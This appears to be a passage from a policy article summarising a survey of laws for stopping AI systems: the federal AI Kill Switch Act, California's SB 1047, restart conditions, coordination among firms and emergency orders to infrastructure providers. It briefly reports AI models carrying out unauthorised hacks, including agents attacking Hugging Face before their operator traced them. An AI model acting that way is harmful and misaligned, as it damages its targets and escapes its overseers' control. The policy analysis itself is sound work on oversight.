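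A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would then check that it had done so. The penalty for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day, so a company at the $500 million threshold could owe a year's covered revenue in 25 days. Other violations would carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, and companies would have 30 days to correct minor ones without penalty.

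Perez lists five advocacy groups that have endorsed the bill, including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. One supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win more customers. That might be true where buyers can compare the controls.

Perez considers the bill the closest American proposal to what is needed but finds gaps in it. Orders would go only to the company that operates the AI system, not to the cloud hosts or gateways that other parts of the system depend on. The orders would have no time limit and no conditions for restarting.

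Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, according to the U.S. Congress. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was its only cosponsor, and the bill went to the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. Lieu said on August 6 that unauthorised hacks by AI models had made it urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Congress had not passed it by early October, when Perez completed his survey. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

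### California's "full shutdown"

California's legislature passed an earlier proposal, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training, the model itself, and every derivative under the developer's control. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability.

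SB 1047 covered more of a model's lifecycle than the federal AI Kill Switch Act, because it expressly included training. It also required developers to state in advance the conditions under which they would shut a model down, which would have made it easier to judge later whether they should have acted. But it focused on global shutdown and had no equivalent to the federal bill's suspension of a single account. Developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but SB 1047 provided no narrower measure to use if it could.

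The words "under the developer's control" also limited the duty. A developer that had published a model's weights would have had to stop its own copies but not those on other people's computers. Much of the model's use could therefore have continued, even under the most complete shutdown requirement in American legislation.

### How long a stop lasts, and who ends it

Under the bill before Congress, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary would have five days to respond, and failure to respond would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order, which is sensible in an emergency, but a mistaken order could easily last a week before anyone outside the department examined it.

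Winning a review is also different from showing that a system is safe to restart. A company that accepts the order was correct and repairs the fault might still have no procedure for getting the order lifted. Perez found no AI law in his survey that states who may authorise a return to service or what evidence is needed.

Aviation has a fuller procedure. In March 2019, after two fatal crashes, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before anyone had established the cause. It set no end date. It lifted the ban in November 2020 with a directive listing the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again. Boeing had to change the software, pilots needed new training, and the FAA reviewed and recertified the design.

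Restarting an AI system could involve the same division of work as returning the grounded Boeing 737 MAX to service. The provider would propose a repair, an independent tester would check it, and the authority that imposed the stop would decide whether the evidence met conditions it had already published. But the 737 MAX grounding lasted twenty months, and an AI model may be obsolete by then. Testing is also harder for AI, because the FAA could specify a repair for a known set of aircraft, while a repaired model may still respond badly to a request that nobody tried. The restart conditions should therefore name the harm to be prevented and the tests to be passed, and let service resume in stages as the provider passes them.

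The condition a stop leaves the system in also matters. In 2013, an engineer parked an oil train above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, relying partly on air brakes. Firefighters dealing with an engine fire shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed, and the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Canadian and American regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train after it stops. For an AI agent, comparable rules might require the operator to cancel scheduled tasks, revoke unused credentials and keep the logs. The EU law requires a high-risk system to be able to halt "in a safe state" but doesn't define the term.

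### Firms that share one deployment

A stop may also require several companies to act in the right order. Suppose the office assistant's provider, the model supplier, the cloud host and the mail service all receive the same warning. If the host cuts the power first, it may destroy the logs that show which emails are still queued. It would be better for the mail service to hold the queue, the provider to block new requests and save the logs, and the host to act only if those steps fail.

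Perez found no AI law that obliges companies sharing a deployment to cooperate in this way. The EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers, but those agreements concern the information and access needed to comply with the law. In an emergency, the law mostly requires companies to notify others, and nobody has to confirm that the whole system has stopped. For example, a deployer must tell the provider and the authority, and the provider must tell its distributors.

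Legal responsibility can also move away from the company that controls the system. A business that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system takes over the provider's legal duties, even if the original developer still runs the model. The original developer must give reasonable technical access, but this duty is mainly to help certify the system.

Voluntary cooperation can work without such duties. When the Conficker worm spread across the internet from November 2008, antivirus companies, internet providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together to contain it. A participant later said that the group couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would quit. Voluntary cooperation is a weak basis for handling an emergency when one member earns money from the system the others want to stop. Perez therefore proposes a plan, agreed before deployment,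 that binds every company whose help would be needed to stop the system.

### Emergency power over infrastructure

Perez also proposes letting a supervising agency give orders to infrastructure companies, including cloud providers, the hosts of models, and the gateways between agents and their tools. The agency could act when necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would have to:

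- identify the activity to stop and limit disruption to other users;
- give reasons;
- expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary;
- state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the company has met them.

The affected companies could also seek prompt review. These terms supply most of what the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out. The June controls lasted 18 days without a published justification. If orders had expired after five days, for example, the government would have had to renew the controls three times and give its reasons each time.

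The power would be most useful when the company running an agent can't or won't stop it, but using it depends on knowing where the agent is running. During the attack on Hugging Face, an agency with this power could have ordered OpenAI's cloud hosts to act if anyone had known that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Until then, the agency could have issued only a much broader order, which would have stopped many innocent customers.

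Broad emergency orders can do lasting damage. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the U.S. government ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court held that the new order didn't violate the first court's ruling. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An agency could likewise renew or reissue an AI order indefinitely unless the law required stronger evidence each time.

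A government could also abuse this power for political ends, using it against a company that had criticised it or a service its opponents relied on, and say the threat was too secret to discuss. Prompt review helps only if the reviewer can see the evidence. An agency with secret evidence could show it to a judge with security clearance and to technical experts independent of both the government and the company.

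American law gives some agencies more emergency power than others. A workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close a plant, because the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. The environmental regulator can issue its own order for up to 60 days when going to court isn't practicable. Requiring a court order first would protect better against abuse, but it would be too slow for many AI incidents. The environmental model fits better, with orders that last only days unless a court extends them.

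Chip makers and power companies can't easily separate one customer's work from another's, so before an agency orders a restriction on hardware or power, it should have to explain why an order to the gateway or model host wouldn't be enough. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, which would reduce the damage if the agency made a mistake.
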